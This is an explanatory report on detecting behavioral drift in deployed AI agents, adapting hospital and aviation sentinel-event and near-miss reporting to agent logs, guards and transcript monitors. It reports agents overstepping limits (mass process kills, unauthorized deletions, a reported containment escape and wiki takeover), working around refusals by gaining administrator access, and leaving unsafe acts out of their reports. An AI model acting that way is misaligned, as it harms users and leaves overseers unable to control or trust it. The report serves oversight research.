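# Tracking behavioral drift in deployed AI agents through sentinel events and near-misses

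## Behavioral drift, sentinel events and near-misses

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a payment system. Its behavior can change after release, sometimes even when no one has changed the model. Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how often or how severely an agent exceeds its authority when doing comparable work. One way to watch for drift comes from hospitals and aviation, where investigators examine every sentinel event (a rare, grave event) and, between these events, count near-misses (the far more common occasions when something nearly went wrong).

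During a long session inside Anthropic, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

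Each of those commands was a tool call, an action that an agent requests. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its instructions, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. The classifier acted as a guard, which checks a tool call before it runs and can block it. A transcript monitor is a model that reads a trajectory, during or after the run, and flags suspect behavior. Anthropic also used a model as a transcript monitor. For sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, the model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

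### Harm, safeguards and luck

A sentinel event is so serious that a single occurrence requires an investigation. The term comes from medicine, where the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) applies it to safety events that reach a patient and cause death, severe harm or permanent harm. The Commission, which accredits American health care organizations, also lists events that count whatever their outcome, including surgery on the wrong patient, transfusion of incompatible blood, and a radiotherapy dose more than 25% above plan.

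An operator of agents can write a similar list. It could include events that Anthropic's severity scale rates highly, such as deleting rows from a production database (7 out of 10) or leaking a company's entire source code (10). Following the hospital list, it could also include acts that count even when they cause no loss, such as an agent switching off the logging of its own actions. One event on the list is reason enough to investigate, but it is very weak evidence of drift, because a single case can occur at almost any underlying rate.

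Near-misses are harder to define, and medical definitions disagree on whether harm must have been avoided by chance alone. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a PSNet primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, first defines a near-miss as an event that caused no injury "only because of chance", but a few lines later allows for "early detection or sheer luck". The US Department of Veterans Affairs' National Center for Patient Safety also includes both chance and timely intervention. The narrow wording would exclude the run with the 2,000 pods, because a guard stopped it. The wider wording is more useful for agents, so a near-miss here is an unauthorized or unsafe act that caused no harm, either because a safeguard stopped it or by luck.

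*Near Miss with Bedside Medications* (Wu, 2011) describes a patient who escaped harm by luck. A 77-year-old man left an emergency department with ten syringes of blood thinner and, by mistake, a syringe of atropine, a drug that speeds up the heart. At home he tried to inject the atropine, but the syringe had no needle, so the liquid squirted harmlessly over his stomach. Wu sorts such events by whether the error reached the patient, as it did here, and whether it hurt him.

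Agents produce both kinds. The guard caught the mass kill before it reached the cluster. In other cases, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, agents inside the company have deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. If a colleague had happened to keep a copy of every branch, that would have been a near-miss by luck. It would have been more worrying, because only the copy would have prevented the damage. It would also have been much harder to count, because a guard can log every refusal, while a lucky escape is found only if somebody reads the trajectory. Statistics that count only harm leave out both kinds of near-miss. For example, the OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts with near-misses, requires that harm occurred.

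### Blocked, anomalous, or a near-miss

The guard's log can differ substantially from a list of near-misses. In Anthropic's own tests, the guard had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, which means it blocked about 40 harmless actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, or about nine. A count of blocked actions would miss those nine, whether or not they caused harm.

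An anomalous tool call is one that is improbable given a baseline of past behavior. The baseline doesn't show whether a call is permitted. An agent's first use of a new payroll tool is anomalous but may be exactly what the user ordered. If an agent skips a safety check every week, skipping it becomes part of the baseline and no longer counts as anomalous. The table gives one real case, the mass kill, and three constructed ones.

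| Tool call | Blocked | Anomalous | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass kill across 2,000 pods | Yes | Very probably | Yes, if the user had not asked for it |
| A deletion that the user requested by name, which the guard misreads | Yes | No | No |
| A deploy that skips its safety check, as it does every week; nothing breaks | No | No | Yes, by luck |
| First use of a payroll tool, on the user's instruction | No | Yes | No |

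The first row includes an "if" because Anthropic's account omits what the user had asked for. Anthropic lists the case among incidents that its guard prevented, so the act was very likely unrequested, but a reviewer would still want to see the instruction. Deciding whether a flagged case was a true near-miss, a false alarm or an authorized act is called adjudication, and a log of refusals cannot replace it.

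### Drift against a fixed standard

An operator needs a fixed standard of authorization to tell whether an agent oversteps more often than it used to. Under the strict standard Anthropic wrote for its guard, the user's words establish what is authorized, and whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern to match them and issues a command to delete them. This fails the standard because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

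Users keep changing which commands need their approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. As such rules spread, users see fewer prompts and refuse fewer commands, even if the agent behaves as before. Measuring drift therefore requires grading old and new trajectories by the same standard, whatever the permission settings were at the time.

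The work has to be comparable as well. Let $w_{k,t}$ be the share of tool calls in period $t$ that belong to task type $k$, and $p_{k,t}$ the rate of unauthorized acts within that type. The overall rate is

$$R_t = \sum_k w_{k,t}\, p_{k,t}.$$

Drift is a lasting change in the $p$ terms, but a change in the $w$ terms alone can also move $R_t$. Suppose an agent oversteps once in 10,000 file edits and once in 100 infrastructure commands. If infrastructure commands grow from 10% to 30% of its calls, with file edits making up the rest, the overall rate rises from about 11 to about 31 per 10,000 calls even though the agent has not changed.

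This happens with real data. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations accumulated over time, even for a version of the agent that had no memory and so could not have learned from earlier messages. The agent's work had changed, because Enron was heading toward collapse and its emails were growing more sensitive.

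### What makes an agent drift

The most obvious cause of behavioral drift is a change of model, which a provider can make without changing the model's name. Customers may never find out, and those who do usually find out by repeating the same tests on the model served under that name.

Changes to the software around the model are easier to overlook than changes to the model itself. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes, none of which was a new model. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort. From March 26, once a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug erased the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's, limiting the text between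 tool calls to 25 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance from this change. The three changes affected different users at different times, and the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files from her own logs, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching first toward editing first. Anthropic's post-mortem does not verify every claim in her audit. The shift is also not quite behavioral drift in the strict sense, because an agent that edits too soon works badly but does not necessarily exceed its authority. But the same settings could plausibly change how often an agent oversteps, and a customer who tracked only the model's name would not have noticed any change.

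Accumulated memory can also cause drift. To separate its effect from that of changing work, Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze an agent's memory after a given number of past interactions, then gave the agent a fixed set of requests that were not added to memory. For the office assistants, they also ran every request with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the run without memory was safe and the unsafe content came from something stored. These violations rose as harmless material accumulated, across several memory designs and with no attacker involved. In one illustration, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question using another diabetic patient's records. The absolute rates are a poor guide to deployment because the main test set deliberately favored requests that had previously caused an agent to fail, but ordinary requests showed the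 same upward trend at a lower level.

The environment is another cause, and it can set off others. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent built on the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, which forced the software to compress the conversation. The agent "lost my original instruction", she wrote, as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. According to *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database, the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

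### Instructions lost in compaction

The agent lost Yue's instruction through context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches that limit, the software typically has a model summarize the history, discards the original and continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent no longer has it. But the user never withdrew the rule, so by a fixed standard it still applies.

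*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreates the inbox case with an open-weight model. The agent deleted nothing without approval in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but made unauthorized deletions in 30 of them afterwards. The compaction summary omitted the instruction to get approval in 75 sessions, and 28 of these (about 37%) ended in an unauthorized deletion, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) that kept it. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of a message telling the agent to continue, so they probably amount to fewer than 100 independent trials. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with violations from 30 to 13.

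A larger experiment supports this. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request that broke the rule. No model complied with the request when the full history was in view. After one compaction, they complied 30% of the time, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose most for arbitrary company rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. Violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message that the software kept intact.

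Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The figures are rough because each pairing had only 15 trials, but the gap is large. An operator who swaps in a cheaper summarizer can therefore make an agent less safe without changing the agent's own model.

Estimates of how often deployed agents lose instructions like this vary widely. The summarizers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of the instructions on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. Wang's team mostly used open-weight summarizers and planted instructions in long conversations, many stitched together from unrelated pieces. Chen set the summaries to be very short. The 81%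 figure is the better guide for coding agents in ordinary use because it comes from real sessions.

The losses behind that figure were uneven. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Losses also accumulate over repeated compactions. On a programming benchmark whose prompt contained three rules against cheating, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two by the tenth. But the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed had begun before any compaction, so lost rules cannot explain how it started. For the real sessions, they measured what the summaries omitted but did not test whether the agents then misbehaved.

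Behavioral drift need not trigger an error message. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) describe systems that drop or misroute information while every component reports success. They propose two measures of the connection between successive messages but say they do not yet have a validated detector.

### Within one run and across weeks

Compaction changes behavior within hours, and a fresh session can undo the change. Behavior can also drift within a run without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a Mistral model's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while the model kept doing nearly everything it was told to do. The title is somewhat too broad, though, since the same model still obeyed three of the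 other four prohibitions at least 87% of the time at turn 25.

Agents can also pick up drift from one another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put recent models in charge of a simulated hedge fund, where they kept to their goal under pressure but often drifted when given a history in which a weaker agent had already done so. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift within a conversation as a random process that can settle at a stable level rather than growing indefinitely.

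Unlike drift within a session, drift across weeks of deployment survives a restart. The Claude Code problems were of this kind and lasted until the company reversed the changes. The weekly rate of unauthorized acts also rises, without any change to the model or its prompt, if users let agents run for longer, because more of the work then happens after several compactions. Comparing sessions of similar length, with a similar number of compactions, helps distinguish this effect from drift across weeks.

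In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated long-run drift in 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Stable systems succeeded at 87.3% of tasks and needed 0.31 human interventions per task, compared with 50.6% and 0.98 for drifted systems. These simulated results are not evidence of how often deployed agents drift. Rath also sorted systems into stable and drifted using an index that includes the rate of human intervention, so the drifted group was bound to look worse on that measure. Rath uses "behavioral drift" more narrowly, to mean new strategies that were absent from an agent's first interactions.

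### From an act to a decision

When an agent does something it had no authority to do, a guard, a transcript monitor or a person may detect it. To act on the detected cases, the operator has to measure their rate relative to the amount of comparable work and test whether that rate has changed by more than chance would explain. Reviewers then read the cases to establish what happened and why.

Errors early in the chain carry through to the end, and review depends on details that people often fail to keep. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that incident reports seldom give the model version, the system prompt or the earlier conversation, which a reviewer needs to tell one cause of drift from another. Twelve of the paper's attempts to recreate reported incidents in simulated environments failed, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.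 With those details, an operator can take the last step in the chain and decide whether to restore an old prompt, tighten a guard, remove a tool or leave the agent as it is.

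## Reporting systems in medicine, aviation and AI

In 1996, the Joint Commission adopted its Sentinel Event Policy, a formal procedure for the worst events in American hospitals. The policy requires accredited organizations to analyze every sentinel event but does not require them to report these events to the Commission.

### From event to follow-up

Suppose an anesthetist numbs a patient's left leg before an operation on the right one. The Commission counts any procedure at the wrong site as a sentinel event, so this qualifies even if the patient is unhurt. Staff look after the patient, explain the mistake to the patient and family, support the colleagues involved and notify the hospital's leaders. The hospital begins an investigation immediately. A hospital that is unsure whether an event qualifies has to analyze it anyway.

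The hospital can then report the event through the Commission's website. A patient safety specialist at the Commission decides whether the event meets the definition and advises the hospital from then on. If the hospital reports the event, it has 45 business days after learning of the event to submit an analysis and a corrective action plan.

The usual method is root cause analysis, in which a team asks "why?" about each step that led to the event until it reaches causes in the system, beyond any one person's conduct. The Commission recommends that teams not treat a human error as a root cause, but find what came before it. It also recommends counting a failure to act as a cause only if someone already had a duty to act. Under these rules, "the anesthetist was careless" is not an acceptable root cause, but "the team had no fixed moment for checking the side before a nerve block" might be.

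The same method works for agents. In the case of Summer Yue's inbox, the analysis starts with the agent ignoring an instruction, which happened because compaction had removed it. Compaction probably removed it because the software kept the instruction in the same history as everything else, with nothing to protect it, and someone can fix that.

The action plan must state who will make each change and when, how the hospital will check that it works, and when the hospital will try something else. At least one action must rank as intermediate or stronger on a scale from the Department of Veterans Affairs. On this scale, training and new written policies are weak, checklists are intermediate, and physical or technical changes that prevent the error are strong. For the inbox agent, repeating the rule after each compaction would be a fairly weak action. The compaction experiments suggest that keeping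 the rule in a message the software never compresses would be stronger.

If the Commission's specialists find the analysis or the plan inadequate, the hospital gets another 15 business days. Once they accept both, the hospital typically tracks a measure of success for at least 120 days, ideally a rate, such as the share of nerve blocks for which staff recorded checking that they had the correct side of the body. The event itself does not affect the hospital's accreditation, though willful failure to respond to it can. Inspectors on routine visits have instructions not to search for sentinel events. These rules make it less risky for a hospital to report an event.

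The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) counts 1,575 reported events, of which organizations reported 1,560 themselves. Nearly half were falls, and 21% of all events ended in death. Joint Commission and National Quality Forum (2026) announced that from January 1, 2027 the Commission will use the Forum's list of serious reportable events in place of its own, so that hospitals no longer have to work with two lists.

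### Near-misses and protection from punishment

Hospitals also collect reports of near-misses, which the Joint Commission calls close calls. Its *Patient Safety Systems* (2024) requires leaders of accredited hospitals to provide a way to report them without blame. The Commission still expects hospitals to discipline reckless acts, and it recommends a formal procedure for telling these from honest mistakes, but nobody should suffer for making a report. It also wants staff to treat a close call as a sign that the system needs improvement, not as proof that the safeguards worked. An operator of AI agents could treat a log of blocked actions the same way.

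Aviation has gone further in protecting people who report. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

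The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA asked NASA to run it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The system began operating in April 1976 and accepts reports from anyone.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how reporters are protected. Each report form has an identity strip, which NASA stamps with the time and returns to the reporter without keeping a copy. NASA then removes other identifying details from the report. The FAA does not ask for the reports and may not use them in enforcement. The protection does not cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with names attached.

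The returned strip has a second use. The FAA may learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
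- the pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

A pilot who makes a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it quickly. To keep the system independent, NASA also bars its analysts from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to lasting changes in how crews work, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. Analysts achieved this mostly by reading the reports closely, and the number of reports mattered little.

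### How much voluntary reporting misses

Researchers can measure how much a reporting system misses by comparing it with a more thorough way of finding the same events. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool'*, compared three methods on the records of 795 patients at three large American hospitals. The methods were the hospitals' own voluntary reports, automated safety indicators from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and the Global Trigger Tool, a structured form of chart review. Trained reviewers using the tool look for triggers, such as an order for an antidote, and when they find one, they read further to see whether the patient was harmed.

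The trigger tool found 354 harmful events, the indicators 35 and the voluntary reports 4. California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds* gives the combined total as 393, in about a third of admissions, so staff had reported roughly 1% of the detected harm. The voluntary reports also missed severe cases. According to amednews (2011), chart reviewers found 14 patients who had needed a life-saving intervention and four who had died, none of whom appeared in the voluntary reports. However, more than half of the trigger tool's events were temporary harms, and many harms in hospital are known complications that a nurse would not think of as incidents. The study also covered only three hospitals, a small and unrepresentative sample.

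In a larger study, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) asked hospitals for any incident reports about harm that its reviewers had already identified in a nationally representative sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reported that the systems had captured an estimated 14% of these events. Staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable. The other 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported in this case. According to Levy's *Tracking Adverse Events* (2012), all 189 hospitals in the sample had a reporting system, and of the 40 events that staff reported, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change of policy.

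The 61% figure is the most useful one for anyone designing a monitor. Most of the missing reports were not filed because of how staff understood the word "harm", so encouraging them to file more would not have fixed the problem.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* again attributed the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 harm events, hospitals missed 49% and captured 94 (about 35%), while the status of the rest was unclear. Severe events were no more likely to be captured than other events.

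This figure is much higher than the earlier 14%, but the later study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals seem to have got better at finding harm largely by relying less on voluntary reports. But they had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events on which the inspector general had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

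### When the number of reports rises

When staff report only a small share of events, a modest change in their willingness to report can outweigh any real change in safety. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful events a year and staff report 5% of them. If the hospital then prevents 200 of these events but also makes reporting easier, and the share reported doubles, the number of reports rises from 50 to 80. The expected number of reports is $N = E \cdot q$, where $E$ is the number of events and $q$ is the share reported, so one cannot tell from $N$ alone whether $E$ or $q$ has changed.

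Definitions matter as well. Reported suicides in the Joint Commission's data rose from 71 in 2023 to 122 in 2024. In 2024, however, the Commission had extended the period after discharge in which a suicide counts from 72 hours to seven days. By its percentages, about 16 of the deaths fell four to seven days after discharge, and under the old rule they would not have counted. The Commission warns readers of its annual review not to draw conclusions about trends, because reporting is voluntary. (Its own policy is less careful, and promotes the same database as a source of information on trends.)

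Pennsylvania runs one of the world's largest reporting systems. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 reports, 3.6% more than in 2024. But the preliminary rate for hospitals fell by 0.5, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days, and reports of the most serious harm fell by 5.8%. Kepner and Jones caution that such changes may come from variation in reporting. About 96% of the reports concerned what state law calls incidents, which are roughly near-misses and which hospitals must also report.

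A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. When reports to a program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) dipped, the foundation said that flying might have become safer but cautioned that employees might be participating less. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, considered lower participation more likely, since NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

Some patient safety researchers have concluded that hospitals put too much effort into collecting reports. Kaveh Shojania, a physician, argued in *The frustrating case of incident-reporting systems* (2008) that reports are a small and skewed sample of what goes wrong and cannot show how often it happens. Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied the form of aviation's reporting systems but not their purpose. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything and took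 a high count as a sign of a good safety culture, when they should have picked out the revealing cases and investigated them well.

Defenders of reporting mostly accept the point about rates but argue that reports have another use. According to ACSF (2026), its data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot yet show how much risk has changed. Reports can also reveal problems that chart review misses. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compared harm found in patients' records with complaints, legal claims and staff reports. Staff had reported only 2% of the harmful events in the records. Yet 332 of the 348 patients who appeared in a report or complaint were not among the 441 whose records showed harm, so a chart review counting harm would have missed their cases.

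Voluntary reports are useful for discovering new kinds of failure but are a poor measure of drift. An operator should therefore read user complaints, but not count them to judge whether an agent is getting worse. Whether near-misses predict accidents is a separate question.

### Duties to report AI incidents

AI has no reporting system comparable to NASA's, though some narrower ones exist. In August 2026, for example, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI expanded its problem reporting network to cover AI errors in patient care (ECRI, 2026).

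The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has the most widely used vocabulary. It distinguishes AI incidents, which require actual harm, from AI hazards, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near-misses and also dangers that have not yet produced any event, such as a flaw that nobody has exploited. The OECD's definitions do not require anyone to report incidents or hazards.

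Three laws create reporting duties for developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets out how signatories can comply. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to largely follow California's text, is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Regime | What a developer must report | Deadline | Near-misses |
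|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | Only as background to a serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only the deception clause |
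| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Largely as in California |

Under the EU code, a developer reporting a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near-misses. The code does not require a report on near-misses alone. The five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches is broader than the others because it covers a model copying its own weights out of the company, which could happen well before anyone is hurt.

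California's deception clause comes closest to a duty to report near-misses, because it does not require injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to produce such deception. The law limits "catastrophic" to dangers such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The attempt to kill processes across 2,000 pods, which a guard stopped, would very probably not have to be reported under any of the three regimes.

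A 2026 case exposed how unclear these duties are. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and took over DseWiki, a German programming site. They posted more than 18,000 messages, evading their restrictions and sharing ways to exploit other systems. Agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The entry classes the episode as an incident because the agents disrupted the site's operation. The entry is machine-written, and the OECD does not present it as its official view, so the details deserve some caution.

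That classification depends on where the agents happened to meet. If they had used a message board inside OpenAI's own network and harmed nobody, the same coordination would have counted as a hazard at most. It would arguably have been just as alarming, but OpenAI would probably have had no clear duty to tell anyone.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that no clear standard exists for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended. This accurately describes the law, under which reporting duties depend mostly on harm. It is less convincing as an excuse for not reporting, because a company can disclose more than the law requires and, according to the OECD's entry, OpenAI has acknowledged failures of transparency.

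In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) also find that AI incidents lack reporting standards, and they criticize New York's law on other grounds. The law selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, which are poor indicators of what an agent can do once it has tools. It also gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file, setting rules on conflicts of interest, and extending reporting to everyone involved in putting a model to use. The last proposal matters most for models with downloadable weights, because their developers usually cannot see what happens after release.

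### Logs instead of volunteers

A hospital usually learns of a near-miss because somebody chose to report it. AI operators can log an agent's tool calls, so they can detect near-misses without waiting for a report. This is probably their greatest advantage over hospitals. They can start with something like chart review, which found almost 90 times as many events as voluntary reports did in the study by Classen and colleagues. They can also review every run, whereas a hospital can usually review only a sample of its charts.

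Developers who keep logs still have to define harm. Hospital staff failed to report most harm because they did not regard it as reportable, and a transcript monitor using an equally narrow definition would miss the same kinds of case. Developers also have to investigate what they log. Matias and Zhang note that after the summer of 2026, developers quickly found incidents resembling OpenAI's at other companies, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The companies could evidently find such cases once they had a reason to look.

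Technology helps less with disclosure than with any other step. Hospitals often fail to disclose even when the law is clear. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 harm events they had captured. They reported five, according to Fierce Healthcare. AI companies have similar reasons to stay quiet, because a report can drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit.

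Aviation protected people who reported problems and sent their reports to a body that could not punish them. Some of this would carry over to AI. An agent has no license to lose, so the protection would have to cover the engineers who notice a problem and perhaps, within limits, their employer. The waiver for pilots is a reasonable model for those limits because it excludes deliberate violations, accidents and repeat offenders, and requires pilots to report within 10 days. The case for sharing reports between companies is at least as strong as it was in aviation in 1974, because many companies build agents on the same few models and much of the same software. If a rule disappears during compaction at one company, it is likely to disappear at others.

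## Turning agent logs into countable events

A log of an agent's tool calls records commands, results and a guard's verdicts, but it doesn't label near-misses. A reviewer has to decide which entries make up an event, whether the agent was allowed to do what it tried, and how bad the result could have been. If the rules for these decisions are vague, a stricter reviewer can raise the count even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

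### What the log supplies

Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, its desktop agent, describes a fairly typical log. The software writes one entry when it decides whether a tool call may run and another when the tool finishes. Entries from the same user prompt share an identifier, so a reviewer can find a refused command together with its retries.

Some entries are easy to misread. The guard's verdict can be "allow", "block", "no verdict" or "unavailable", but a check that fails partway can also end as a "block", so a fault in the guard could look like a burst of misbehavior by the agent. Unless an administrator changes a setting, current versions also export only metadata, so a reviewer would see that the guard had refused a shell command but not what the command was. Another log format from Anthropic records whether a setting, a script or the user decided on each call. It also distinguishes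 calls the user rejected from calls the user aborted, since someone who aborts may just have changed their mind.

### Seven fields for each event

The log can show what the agent attempted, whether it ran and often what stopped it. The other fields in the table require judgment.

| Field | Codes |
|---|---|
| Attempted | The act and its target, in a phrase |
| Authorized | Yes, no or unclear, with the instruction or policy that settles it |
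| Ran | No; partly; yes, without harm; yes, with harm |
| Stopped by | Guard, user, missing permissions, technical error, the agent itself, or nothing |
| Reversible | Easily, with effort, or not at all |
| Potential severity | 0 to 10, for the harm that was likely if the act had run and nobody had stepped in |
| After a refusal | Stopped, asked, took a permitted route, retried, or worked around the refusal; and whether the agent told the user |

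Authorization depends on the operator's policies as well as the user's request. For example, a customer may ask an airline's agent to cancel a flight, but the airline allows cancellations only after the agent checks the booking date.

These rules then sort the records:

- An unauthorized act that ran is a sentinel event if it did harm rated 7 or higher, or if it is on the operator's list of acts that always count, such as switching off logging.
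- Any other unauthorized act that did harm is an ordinary incident.
- Any other unauthorized act that could have done harm is a near-miss, whether a safeguard stopped it or it ran and luck prevented the harm.
- An authorized act that the guard refused is a false alarm.

Under these rules, a blocked act is never a sentinel event, even if the operator would surely want to investigate it, as with a blocked attempt to publish all of the operator's source code. Keeping the label for acts that ran lets the operator see what got through by counting sentinel events and incidents. To look for drift, the operator should count all unauthorized acts, including blocked ones, because a better guard turns incidents into near-misses without changing the agent.

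The operator should keep cases with unclear authorization in the data and can report a range. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which covers 487 public disclosures about AI agents. Of the records where they judged that an agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. Some of those judgments were debatable, and resolving them all one way or the other gives a range of 27% to 42%.

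### Rating severity

Anthropic's 0-to-10 scale starts at 0 for a fully reversible act in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Coders should rate the harm that was reasonably likely rather than the worst possible harm, because almost any mistake with administrator rights could in theory ruin a company.

Other scales mix severity with reversibility. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures in public bug reports about coding tools and rated 326 of them high or critical. In one, a developer asked for a cloud setup that should have cost about $30, but the agent chose an oversized database, and six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400. This failure rates 5 out of 5 because the money was gone. Inventing a project history to hide errors rates 4 because someone could repair the damage. The bill would probably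 rate near the bottom of Anthropic's scale. The share of failures rated high or critical is also a poor guide to ordinary use, since few people report trivial oversteps.

Average severity scores can hide severe events. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons 25% of the time with one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. The two might get similar average scores for cooperating with misuse. The number of events at or above a fixed severity is more informative.

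### After a refusal

An agent can do something worse after hitting an obstacle than the act it first attempted. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a denied permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity. One agent lacked permission to read a file. It searched the machine, found that it could act as administrator, and printed its entire environment, which included the secret in the file and the researchers' API key.

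Agents left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports, so the field also records whether the agent told the user. The researchers chose errors that would tempt an agent, so the 65% figure does not estimate the rate in everyday work. The coding seems sound, because it flagged only three behaviors, two of them minor, in 406 successful runs without errors.

### Coding Anthropic's cases

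Anthropic has published descriptions of three actions that its guard prevented inside the company, and three earlier ones come from its incident log. The table's severity ratings are rough estimates.

| Attempted | Authorized | Ran | Stopped by | Reversible | Potential severity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
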